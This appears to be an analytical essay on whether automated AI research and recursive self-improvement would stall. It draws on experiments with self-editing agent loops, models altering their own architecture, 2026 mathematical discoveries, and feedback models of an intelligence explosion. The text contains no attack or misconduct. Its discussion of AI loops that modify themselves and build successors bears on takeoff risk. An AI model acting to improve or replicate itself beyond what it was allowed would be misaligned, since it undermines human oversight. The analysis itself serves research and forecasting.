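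Another remedy is to keep an archive, so that the search has many starting points. The Darwin Gödel Machine did far worse without its archive, but removing the archive also removed selection, because each new working agent replaced its parent even if it was worse. A version that always edited the highest-scoring agent is a better test of whether variety helps, because it kept selection but lost most of the branching. It scored lower than the full system, but that could have been bad luck in a single run.

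Repeated self-training can lose ideas even when nothing selects against them. Suppose a model can produce 100 kinds of idea, all equally likely. It writes 100 ideas, and its successor learns only from those and produces each kind in the same proportions. If each new model is trained this way, on average 63 kinds survive the first round and 47 the second. The rest disappear by chance, and a model trained only on its predecessor's output can't recover them. Researchers call this kind of loss model collapse.

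The example also suggests a remedy, which is to keep the original 100 ideas in the training data so that no kind disappears for good. Adding results that have passed an independent test can also widen the range, because a proof or a successful experiment may contain something the earlier model was very unlikely to produce. But the test has to accept many kinds of result, or it will narrow the range.

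### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could answer open-ended research questions. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent that had no access to the paper. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike what it has seen before. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and graphics processors for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

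The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including literature reviews, hundreds of experiments and repairs to broken computing environments. Their initial hypotheses were also close to those of the human authors. Both reviewers complained that the papers made no novel contribution, yet they gave the first paper 3 out of 4 for originality and the second 2 out of 4. Neither paper scored higher on any other criterion.

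The agents went wrong mainly in how they pursued their ideas. The one studying personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration and planned to compare three methods, but after five hours it settled on the first, which had given some encouraging results. The other rejected one hypothesis after another based on small experiments, then wrote a paper concluding that the whole approach didn't work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed tests.

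After seeing agents commit too early in trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues barred the two research agents from writing up results for the first 48 hours unless another agent judged that they had explored enough. Both still settled too soon and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Their AI reviewers found many of the faults that human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither fundamentally changed direction after the first ten hours.

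The agents had other ideas but abandoned them, and their later work consisted of variations on one early choice. From outside, this looks much like running out of new ideas. Sampling more ideas would not have helped much unless the agents had also become better at deciding which to keep testing.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced nearly all the same problems, so the failures were not specific to one model, though newer models may do better. Kirgis's co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgement, or had become locked into an early belief.

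### The discoveries of 2026

Mathematics provides much stronger evidence that models can find something new. The results were still modest in 2025, when mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), one of the mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano, says the team got each result in a day or two. He thought an expert in the right field might have needed a few months.

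By late 2026, AI was solving problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mentioned them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

Only a minority of the models' results were counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by checking enough cases. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found a similar share in OpenAI's October release, with counterexamples for 78 of the 372 problems. By OpenAI's own count, the release fully solved 63% of those problems and settled special cases of another 27%.

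The clearest case of discovery without human help is a new algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions on *n* yes-or-no variables, each involving at most three of them, can all be true at once. Trying every combination takes 2^*n* steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that any algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so it beats every such bound for large enough *n*.

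An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, with no human input, while writing 14 million tokens (short pieces of text). People at Anthropic then helped improve the presentation. The paper cites work on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, and on the complexity of tensors, which are grids of numbers with any number of dimensions. According to the paper's listing, humans understand "some parts" of the text.

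An OpenAI model also refuted the hypothesis that month, with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic describes the two efforts as independent. Human scientists often make the same discovery independently, but this case may also be a sign that models from different companies tend to produce similar ideas. If so, running several companies' models side by side would add less variety than one might expect from the number of models.

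Many of the new proofs probably combine known methods. The mathematician Roman Sauer wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that his favourite trick was replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He found the same trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and called both solutions "deeply creative". He also repeated a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they use over and over.

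Recombining known techniques can therefore achieve a lot. A model that knew 1,000 techniques and never invented another would still have more than 166 million combinations of three to try. Almost all would be useless, so the hard part is picking good ones. AM could also combine the concepts it had, but the share of useful results collapsed. The 2026 models found valuable combinations often enough to solve problems that specialists had failed to solve.

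The search for elliptic curves of high rank is a narrower kind of progress. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain type of cubic equation. Its rank is the number of independent solutions in fractions needed, together with a finite number of others, to generate all the rest. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude beat the record in days, after mathematicians had searched for years. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32.

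Quanta's column *Transformation* reported in November that these searches used a technique the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Andrej Dujella's online tables credit the curve in *Rank ≥ 31* to Alpöge and Howell, and the one in *Rank ≥ 32* to Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li. Each record is a real discovery, and nobody knows whether ranks have a limit. But a curve of rank 32 is the same kind of result as one of rank 31, like the ever-longer strings of ones and zeros in Channon's example. A search could keep breaking this record without anyone having a new idea about how to find such curves.

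### Where the variety came from

The 2026 results refute the claim that language models can only repeat their training data. They are weaker evidence about whether a single research loop, running without human intervention, would keep finding new kinds of results.

Much of the variety in the ideas came from the problems. Si and colleagues drew about 4,000 ideas from a model and got some 200 distinct ones. OpenAI gave a later model about 4,000 different problems and got results on 372. The later model was far better, but each new problem also changed the probabilities from which it drew its ideas. Mathematicians had posed those problems over many decades. A loop that wrote its own problems might produce mostly duplicates.

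The runs were also short and mostly separate. Leech and colleagues put the average cost of an OpenAI result at roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. Eurisko slowed after hundreds of hours of building on its own discoveries, and none of the 2026 runs involved anything comparable. The rapid progress since 2025 came from a series of new models. People helped train those models and produce some of the best results. For example, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with internal Claude models.

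If AI systems take over the training of new models, retraining will become part of the loop and could replenish the supply of ideas. AI research also generates some of its own problems, because each new model fails in ways that its developers did not expect. The systems could work on those failures without waiting for a person to pose a question. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also got unexpected results, and they mostly responded by narrowing their claims.

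## Would limits of representation or knowledge stop automated AI research?

Lenat first blamed Eurisko's difficulties on code that had grown too long for small edits to improve, and later on how little the program knew about the world. Language models can edit long programs and have learned from much of what people have published. Both problems are therefore smaller for automated AI research, although parts of each remain.

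### What code can express and what edits can reach

A representation may be unable to express a better candidate, as when the sorting language lacks the instruction BC. Or it may be able to express the candidate but offer no path to it through small useful changes. Only the second problem is a serious worry for a loop that edits ordinary code. Zhang and colleagues, for example, built their hyperagents in Python, which can express any algorithm a computer can run.

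A search can still fall far short of the best solution its language can express. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models look for faster ways to train a small model to a set loss. The starting code took 35.9 minutes, and the best version from ten rounds of search took 19.7. People competing on a public leaderboard had already got the time down to 2.1 minutes, so code could express a recipe about nine times as fast as the one the search found. Newer agents have beaten experts at this kind of task without a new programming language.

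The size of a "small change" depends on the variation operator. Crossover swaps one branch of a program, while a language model can rewrite a routine and everything that depends on it in a single edit. Suppose an improvement needs two changes, each useless alone, and a random edit has a 4% chance of making each one. A random search would need about 625 attempts on average to make both in the same edit. A model that has learned from other programs that the two changes belong together can propose both in one edit.

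### How often the edits work

Most changes that AI models propose now run, but far fewer improve results. Si and colleagues tested 50 ideas per model and found that Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could each turn over 90% of their own ideas for training language models into working experiments. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) let agents run 1,197 experiments on three training tasks, with no human choosing or repairing experiments along the way. Only 45 of the experiments beat the best earlier result.

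*Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) analysed logs from AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve the code behind published machine-learning papers. The success rate in these logs was much higher.

| Search | Changes tried | Ran properly | Improved the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench run (2025) | 80 | 49% | – |
| Karpathy's autoresearch (2026) | 700 | – | 3% |
| AIDE² (2026) | 99 | – | 7% |
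| Ning and colleagues | 1,197 | 53% | 4% |
| AutoSOTA, first two rounds | – | – | 70% |
| AutoSOTA, sixth round onwards | – | – | 43% |

The starting points probably explain much of the difference. AutoSOTA starts from code that researchers wrote for a paper, whereas three-quarters of Ning and colleagues' experiments tried to beat the record in a public contest. A low success rate is also tolerable when experiments run quickly. At 100 experiments a night, a 3% rate gives three improvements a night. Eurisko's circuit search produced useful designs at a much lower rate.

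### Why the rate falls

In the AutoSOTA logs, the average gain from a helpful change also fell, from 3.6% to 0.3%. Lenat would say the code had become harder to edit. Another possible explanation is that the easy improvements had run out. Ji and Ding found evidence for a third, which is that the system had become worse at choosing which changes to try.

Ji and Ding showed a language model two proposed code changes and asked which would help more. They asked again with the order reversed and counted only consistent answers. Early in a run, the model was right 82.8% of the time. After three or more successful changes, it was right only 56.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Ji and Ding then gave it a few one-line records of similar changes from the same run and whether each had worked. Its accuracy on the late decisions rose to 83.5%. The code had grown just as much with the records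 as without them, so its length can't be the main reason for the poor choices.

Better choices also delayed the plateau. Ji and Ding ran Karpathy's loop for 100 experiments, five times with each method:

| How the loop chose each experiment | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Ran the only idea proposed | 7.1% |
| Ran the first of several ideas | 6.9% |
| Compared several ideas and ran the best | 8.4% |
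| Did the same with records of similar attempts | 10.7% |

The ordinary loop mostly levelled off after 50 experiments, while the one with records kept improving. Both used the same programming language, evaluator and number of training runs, although the comparisons took extra model time. So the ordinary loop had not reached the limit of its representation. The records didn't make useful changes more common, however, and the shrinking gains suggest that such changes do become rarer.

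Loops can also start to repeat the same kinds of change. In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran similar loops for 500 rounds on four tasks. The agents kept changing different lines of code, but the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50% to 70%. By round 300, the gains on the loops' own measures were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as the gains on separate tests. The researchers prevented most of this narrowing by favouring neglected kinds of change, rejecting near-copies of earlier ones and going back to an older version when gains failed to carry over.

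*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) reports a similar result for network designs. Designs sampled from a language model improved quickly and then stalled, but a systematic search starting from the stalled design improved it further. In each of these cases, the representation could express a better solution, and a different search method found it.

### What reading can't supply

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, achieves much of what Lenat wanted from Cyc without anyone typing in the facts. It gives a model everyday facts, textbook science, published methods and a lot of code, as well as the knowledge of neighbouring fields that Lenat thought people needed to draw analogies. Ning and colleagues' agents needed to know existing techniques, because they improved all three training recipes mainly by combining and adapting them.

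Pretraining can't supply the results of experiments that nobody has run, but it helps a model guess them. When one of two changes had helped and the other hadn't, Ji and Ding's model picked the right one 79.5% of the time with no record of earlier attempts. Its guesses became unreliable as changes accumulated, perhaps because published work contains little about that particular combination. A research loop can get the missing facts by running the experiments, which takes time and computing power, so this kind of ignorance needn't stop progress.

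Unwritten craft knowledge is a harder problem. Experienced researchers seldom write down their sense of which small results will hold up in a larger model or when a failing idea deserves another week. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared agents' research proposals with human researchers' work. On average, the agents reached 26% of the human level on one measure of agreement and 18% on another. More context made little difference. Models that might have seen the human papers in training matched fewer of the ideas than models trained too early to have seen them.

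This suggests that more reading won't close the gap, though the models also differed in other ways. Agreement with people is also an imperfect measure of taste, since an agent could score badly by proposing good ideas that nobody else had considered. The evidence that craft knowledge matters is stronger where agents had to act on their judgement, as when one of Kirgis and colleagues' agents rejected a whole approach after a few small tests. People learn this judgement by doing research and seeing how it turns out, and a loop could learn it the same way if it can use its own results.

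### Can a loop build on its own discoveries?

Haase's closure condition requires a program's discoveries to be in a form its own rules can use. Loops that edit code meet the simplest version of this condition, because each accepted change becomes part of the program that the next change modifies.

In one of Ning and colleagues' runs, later agents built on an earlier agent's discovery. An agent working on nanochat noticed that some layers used a slow routine for attention, the operation that relates each word to others in the text. It changed the design so that all 12 layers could use a faster one. Later agents used the time saved to train the model on more text, which produced the largest single gain of the run. The model's CORE score eventually rose from 0.1618 to 0.2244.

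Agents that kept the improved code still did much worse without a record of earlier experiments. In a separate test, Ning and colleagues hid that record from the agents but gave them the best code so far and its score. These agents found 3 improvements in 200 experiments, with none in the last 125, while agents with the record found 16. The agents without the record also kept making the same mistake, and 61.5% of their experiments exceeded the evaluation time limit, compared with 19.0% for agents with it. There was only one run of each kind, but the difference is large.

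The form of the record also matters. On late decisions, Ji and Ding's model was right 70.8% of the time when it saw the full history, 80.9% when it saw a summary, and more often still when it saw a few relevant records. Adding the reasons for past failures made it less accurate. AM, which stored numbers as rows of identical symbols, had a more severe version of the same problem.

### What each kind of loop can change

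Zhang and colleagues' hyperagents edit only the code around a language model. The system in *SIA* (2026) also trains the model. *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), from the AI company doubleAI, describes an agent that changes a neural network's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers and the calculations they perform.

| Loop | What it can change | What it can't change |
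|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | Prompts, tools, stored notes, workflow and its own method of editing | The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its architecture |
| *SIA* | The code around the model, and the model's weights | The model's architecture |
| doubleAI | The network's layers, training data, objective and learning rule | The goal and the rules of the process, which people set |

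Changing only the code can achieve a good deal. In *Self-Harness* (2026), three models each improved their scores on all three benchmarks by editing the software around them. A model can also write down what it learns, but it has to find and reread its notes each time, and its basic skill at proposing changes stays the same.

Training can build discoveries into a model, but it can also narrow the range of ideas the model proposes. Si and colleagues trained a model to suggest research ideas, rewarding it according to how well each idea worked in an experiment. The average idea improved but the best ideas did not, because the model settled on a few that were easy to carry out. An automated research system that trains the model proposing its ideas could likewise explore a narrower range of them while its average score rose.

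An automated research loop can train new networks without improving itself. The agents in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* rewrite a program for solving optimisation problems, including the neural network that controls it, and then train that network. The language model that proposes the changes stays fixed. Karpathy's autoresearch also trains a model that plays no part in the next round. For the loop to improve itself, the new model has to take over the research.

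doubleAI tried a small version of this. It let DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash add a layer of ordinary program code to its own network, and the model's accuracy on two 2026 mathematics contests rose from 64% to 71%. This shows that a model can usefully alter its own architecture. It doesn't show that the altered model was any better at designing the next alteration.

### Is today's architecture itself the limit?

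Some researchers think the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, itself limits what these models can represent. On this view, better prompts, more data and more training can bring a system closer to that limit but can't raise it.

Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, give a formal version that applies to every fixed architecture. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. If a closed system follows fixed rules from a fixed starting state, anyone could reproduce its history from a description of the system and the number of steps, *t*:

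*K*(history up to step *t*) ≤ *K*(system) + *K*(*t*) + a constant

*K*(*t*) grows only about as fast as log₂ *t*, so a trillion steps add roughly 40 bits, plus a small overhead. Standish had used similar reasoning when he replaced Tierra's random-number algorithm.

The bound is correct but has little bearing on whether AI research will plateau. Hegelich and colleagues accept that it covers all physical systems, which would include human scientists. The bound also allows endless discovery in the ordinary sense. A short program that checked every possible proof would eventually find every theorem that follows from its axioms, although its history would have very low Kolmogorov complexity. A research loop also isn't a closed system, because its experiments bring in outside information.

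A more worrying argument is that if transformers represent some kinds of idea badly, the language model that proposes changes in these loops will seldom propose those ideas. A better architecture could be one of them. The loop would then keep refining transformers, and researchers could not tell from its rising scores what it was missing.

There is some evidence that such limits would stop automated AI research. Transformers often fail on inputs longer than those in their training data, and doubleAI cites earlier studies in which scaling alone did not fix this. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models tend to propose architectures that follow a narrow set of patterns from their training data. At least 157 of Ning and colleagues' experiments changed the architecture, and none produced anything as new as the transformer was when it was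 introduced.

Mathematical results from 2026 are evidence against a low ceiling. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude models in November. Proof checkers have confirmed both results. If these models are transformers, then transformers can make discoveries that had defeated specialists for decades. A model can also get around some weaknesses of its network by writing and running a program, so the whole system can do things that a single pass through the network cannot.

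In the most informative experiment, doubleAI trained a transformer to carry out classical algorithms on inputs of certain sizes. It did well on those sizes but failed on the ones in between, even after twice as much training. When an AI agent added layers of program code to the network during training, accuracy on the in-between sizes rose from 33% to 79%. The original architecture limited what this network learned, as the critics argue, but the agent found a way past the limit once it could edit the architecture.

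That was a small network with a known fault, and nobody has shown that a loop can find a general replacement for the transformer. Ning and colleagues' agents failed to find one, but this is weak evidence that it can't be done. Their experiments trained small models for at most 90 minutes, so the evaluator would probably have rejected any design whose advantages appeared only at a much larger scale.

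## Does each improvement pay for the next?

An AI research loop with a good evaluator, a supply of new ideas and a flexible architecture could still plateau if each improvement helps too little with finding the next one. Yudkowsky thought this had happened to Eurisko, and he illustrated the problem in 2008 with a much simpler program.

### A compiler that speeds itself up

An optimising compiler turns source code into instructions that a computer can run, and looks for ways to make those instructions faster. It is itself a program, so it can optimise its own code. Suppose it has a time limit, and always reaches it before running out of possible speed-ups. The first pass makes the compiler 20% faster. On the second pass it gets through 20% more work in the same time and finds 20% more speed-ups, which brings the total gain to 24%. A third pass brings the total to 24.8% and a fourth to 24.96%,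 and no number of further passes brings it above 25%.

Each pass adds a fifth of what the one before it added. If the first gain is *g*, and every round adds *k* times as much as the previous round, the total approaches

*g* + *gk* + *gk*² + … = *g*/(1 − *k*)

as long as *k* is below 1. For the compiler, this is 20/(1 − 0.2) = 25. If *k* is exactly 1, every round adds the same amount, and if it is higher, the additions keep growing. The table gives the total gain, in percentage points, for a first gain of 20:

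| Rounds | *k* = 0.2 | *k* = 0.9 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 25 | 82 | 100 | 122 |
| 10 | 25 | 130 | 200 | 319 |
| 50 | 25 | 199 | 1,000 | about 23,000 |

The compiler plateaus even though there are always faster programs to find, its language can express them, and measuring running time would always reveal them. A harder test or a richer language would therefore make no difference. The compiler needs a higher *k*, meaning improvements that make it better at finding more improvements.

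A loop with a low *k* stalls if left alone, but with steady outside help it can keep progressing, even very fast. Suppose people contribute a 20-point gain every round, and each contribution sets off a series of smaller gains. With *k* at 0.2, progress settles at 25 points a round. With *k* at 0.9, it climbs towards 200 points a round, ten times what people contribute.

### When ideas get harder to find

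Research differs from the compiler example because researchers usually find the easy ideas first. Economists describe this with a parameter, *r*, the returns to research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, apply it to software efficiency, which rises as training a model to a given standard takes less computing power. Doubling the research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^*r*, so twice the effort gives four times the efficiency if *r* is 2, but only 1.41 times if *r* is 0.5.

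The value 1 becomes important once AI systems do the research. Doubling software efficiency then allows the same chips to run twice as many AI researchers. In the standard model, efficiency *A* grows at a rate proportional to

*N*^*λ*/*A*^*β*

where *N* is the number of researchers, *λ* allows for duplicated work, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The returns *r* are *λ*/*β*. If *N* rises in step with *A*, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*), which increases over time if *r* is above 1 and falls if it is below. With *λ* = 1 and a first doubling that takes one year, the model gives:

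| *r* | Years for each successive doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 … | Unlimited growth within 3.4 years |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 … | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.5 | 1, 2, 4, 8 … | Ever slower growth, with no ceiling |

A research programme with *r* below 1 (the last row) can keep improving forever, though more and more slowly, whereas a compiler with *k* below 1 plateaus at a maximum speed.

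Ho and Whitfill first estimated *r* by using the number of published papers as a measure of research effort. Their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the uncertainty was large enough to include values on both sides. They then tried figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Each year, computing power grew about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency across the industry roughly tripled. In logarithms, with computing power given two-thirds of the weight because it took about two-thirds of the spending, this gives

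*r* ≈ 1.1/(0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This estimate comes from a period when staff and computing power were both growing. If AI supplied unlimited researchers but the number of chips stayed the same, only labour's contribution to research effort would grow. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates by three, which puts all of them below 1 and the OpenAI figure at about 0.3.

None of these numbers is reliable. Paper counts in one field miss ideas borrowed from another, such as the transformer's use of a type of connection inspired by computer vision. Figures from one company leave out academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so the true returns could be higher. The model was also designed for economies that grow by a few per cent a year. It treats better researchers as if they were more researchers, but Ho and Whitfill point out that unlimited copies of GPT-2 would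 probably achieve very little.

The factor of three depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this with 2014 to 2024 data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

Computing power may not stay fixed either. More capable AI earns money, which buys more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model both this economic loop and the research loop in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their simulation, automating all software research and 5% of work in other sectors leads to unlimited growth within six years. Real growth would run into some limit first, but the simulation shows that an *r* below 1 in software alone doesn't rule out explosive growth.

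### Where the 15% threshold comes from

Cunningham and colleagues got their threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, a 15% gain in research productivity for each one-point rise on an index of AI capability, by multiplying three quantities:

- **The return to research**, which they put at 1, because software efficiency and research effort both seemed to be tripling every year.
- **The effect of capability on research effort**, which is the unknown.
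- **The effect of software efficiency on capability**, which they put at 6.5, based on how scores on the capability index rise with computing power.

The product must be more than 1, so the unknown must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

The 9% figure for recent years comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points on the index since Anthropic launched its coding agent, so a fourfold increase works out to about 9% per point, compounded. Multiplying 0.09 by 6.5 gives a loop strength of roughly 0.6, which plays much the same role as *k*.

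Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the average may be well below 9%. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. If half of the fourfold gain, a doubling, had come in the last four points, each of those points would have been worth 19%, which is above the threshold. The return to research is uncertain too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing faster than efficiency, the return is below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

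The acceleration could also be temporary if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 10 units of computing power, and AI can improve only the second. If AI repeatedly halves the computing power the second process uses, each halving saves half as much as the one before. The total falls from 20 units to 15, 12.5 and 11.25, but never below 10.

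### Compute, waiting and review

Experiments use most of a laboratory's research computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's in 2024 and final training runs took the rest. If every new idea needs an experiment, a laboratory with ten times as many ideas and the same number of chips must leave most of them untested. Better judgement about which ideas to test would help, as it did in Ji and Ding's runs of Karpathy's loop. But some ideas may produce gains only in larger models. Cunningham and colleagues cite one set of estimates in which training algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones.

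Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines several bottlenecks in one number, which works like the reproduction number of a disease:

*R* = *χa*/*σ*

Here *a* is how much a gain in capability could raise research productivity, *χ* is the fraction of that benefit that remains after testing, review and integration into the next system, and *σ* is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Suppose a one-point gain could raise productivity by 3% but makes the remaining problems 2% harder. If half of the benefit remains, *R* is 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75 and the gains fade. If better review raises that fraction to 80%, *R* is 1.2 and the gains compound. In this model, a laboratory could raise *R* above 1 by changing how it checks and uses AI's work, without a smarter AI and with people still involved.

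Evidence from ordinary software suggests that much of AI's benefit to coding is lost before release. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. At the upper figure, releases per unit of coding activity fell by more than half. Releases are not research results, but research code also has to be tested and reviewed before anyone can build on it.

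Burtsev also finds that the time between an improvement and its use in the next system limits how fast gains can compound. With *R* at 1.2 and a six-month development cycle, a gain can grow by a factor of at most 1.2² = 1.44 a year, however many researchers work on each cycle. *R* can also fall back below 1 as a field's opportunities run out, until a new approach creates new ones.

Laboratories that learn from each other can pass the threshold together even if none would alone. Suppose each unit of progress at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 units of further progress there and 0.4 at the other. Each laboratory's gains would fade if it worked alone, but together the two have an *R* of 1.1. Estimates of *R* based on a single laboratory could therefore be too low.

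Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines what it calls the generation time, the time taken to go round the loop once. In a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on the computers they improve, so each doubling in speed halves the time to the next. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes a year and the third takes six months, so the speed becomes infinite after four years. Infinite speed requires generation times to shrink towards zero. If no cycle can take less than a month, the doublings speed up for about four years and then continue at one a month.

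Such a floor seems very likely, since training runs and new chip factories take time. Some loops are much faster, such as an agent that rewrites its own tools in seconds, but they change only a small part of the system and would probably soon run out of improvements. Forethought thinks progress would likely go through four phases: growth at the speed of human research, acceleration as AI shortens the cycle, fast but steady exponential growth, and a plateau near some limit. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into one.

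The AI researcher Nathan Lambert is more sceptical in his 2026 Interconnects essay, *Lossy self-improvement*. He accepts that AI is improving AI but expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential, for three reasons. AI is best at optimising one measure, while leading researchers have to make many ideas work together. Adding more agents brings diminishing returns, because they have similar ideas and need people to supervise them. People will also continue to compete for expensive computing power.

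Lambert illustrates the second reason with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a fraction *p* of the work can be shared among *n* agents and the rest must happen in sequence, the speed-up is 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*). When 80% of the work can be shared, the speed-up is 3.6 with ten agents and 4.8 with a hundred, and it can never exceed 5. He argues that a person might manage to direct 30 or 40 agents a day, but that few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks.

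The argument is strong as long as people assign the tasks. It weakens if AI systems can assign them too, because the sequential part of the work would then also shrink. Lambert also doubted that models would make the more novel discoveries needed for a new approach to AI. He wrote in March 2026, before models solved many long-standing problems in mathematics, so that doubt is now less convincing. Those results do less to weaken his point about balancing many measures at once, because a proof needs to satisfy only one checker.

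### What laboratories say about their own speed

Laboratories report large gains, but mostly in output that is easy to count. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic says that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of its coding agent. The amount of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. More code doesn't necessarily mean more research progress, and the engineers' estimate of their productivity gain was half as large. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported an even smaller gain, of 1.4 to 2 times.

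Anthropic has also compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, which is more relevant to *k*. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The models therefore improved at the part of research that Lambert thought would be slow to automate, though Anthropic chose and graded the test itself.

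In November 2026 Willison quoted a prediction that Claude would find "compute multipliers" entirely by itself, so that their number would grow faster and faster. Compute multipliers are changes that get more out of the same computing power. Their gains multiply, so two multipliers of 1.1 give 1.21. But the acceleration would sustain itself only if each multiplier also made the next one easier to find, by enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of the search.

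### Hall's scientific community

The older programs suggest that *k* is normally low. Hall took this record seriously in 2007 and added two arguments for why a learning machine might always reach a limit. The first is that every known animal has a limit on what it can learn, and a chimpanzee will never build an AI however long it tries. The second is that any system that learns quickly must favour some kinds of explanation over others, so it will eventually get stuck when the right explanation is of a kind it neglects.

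Hall thought science had escaped both limits. An individual scientist may get stuck, but other scientists have different preferences, and someone like Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift, can be right when the rest of the field is wrong. The community can try many ways of thinking until one fits, and Hall saw no upper bound on what it could learn. A machine with human-level intelligence could be copied to form such a community, so he concluded that unlimited self-improvement was possible.

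Hall thought feedback could continue without limit only once there was a community of AI systems at the level of research scientists. In his view, AM and Eurisko stalled because they were far below this threshold, and their failure is weak evidence about systems above it. He also expected the threshold to slow any takeoff, because early human-level AIs would be more like secretaries and truck drivers than researchers. AI has developed in almost the opposite order, with programming and mathematics among the first skills to reach expert level.

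The example of science supports a weaker conclusion than Hall drew. Science has kept going for centuries, but with ever more people and money. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from industries as different as farming and semiconductors that steady progress has needed constantly growing research effort. A loop with *k* below 1 behaves the same way when it gets outside help. Science may have no limit on what it can discover and still be unable to speed up, or even keep its pace, without more scientists.

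AI could change this because it can increase the number of researchers. A discovery in geology doesn't create more geologists, but a discovery that halves the cost of running an AI researcher doubles the number a laboratory can afford. Hall's threshold therefore matters more as the point at which research starts to produce its own workforce than as a level of intelligence. Whether growth then accelerates still depends on *r* and the supply of chips.

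A community of AI researchers may also lack the variety that Hall relied on. Copies of one model share its preferences, and agents in several recent experiments kept returning to the same few kinds of idea. Such a community could get stuck as Hall feared an individual would.

### Fast progress and what drives it

People who expected the feedback to fade quickly have a poor recent record. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who had predicted other questions unusually well, were among the least accurate, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

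This affects how much weight to give forecasts of an acceleration. In August 2025 superforecasters gave an 8% chance, and experts a 20% chance, that growth in effective computing power, which counts both chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Todd's results suggest that both figures may be too low. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. By the same reasoning, his estimate could be a little high.

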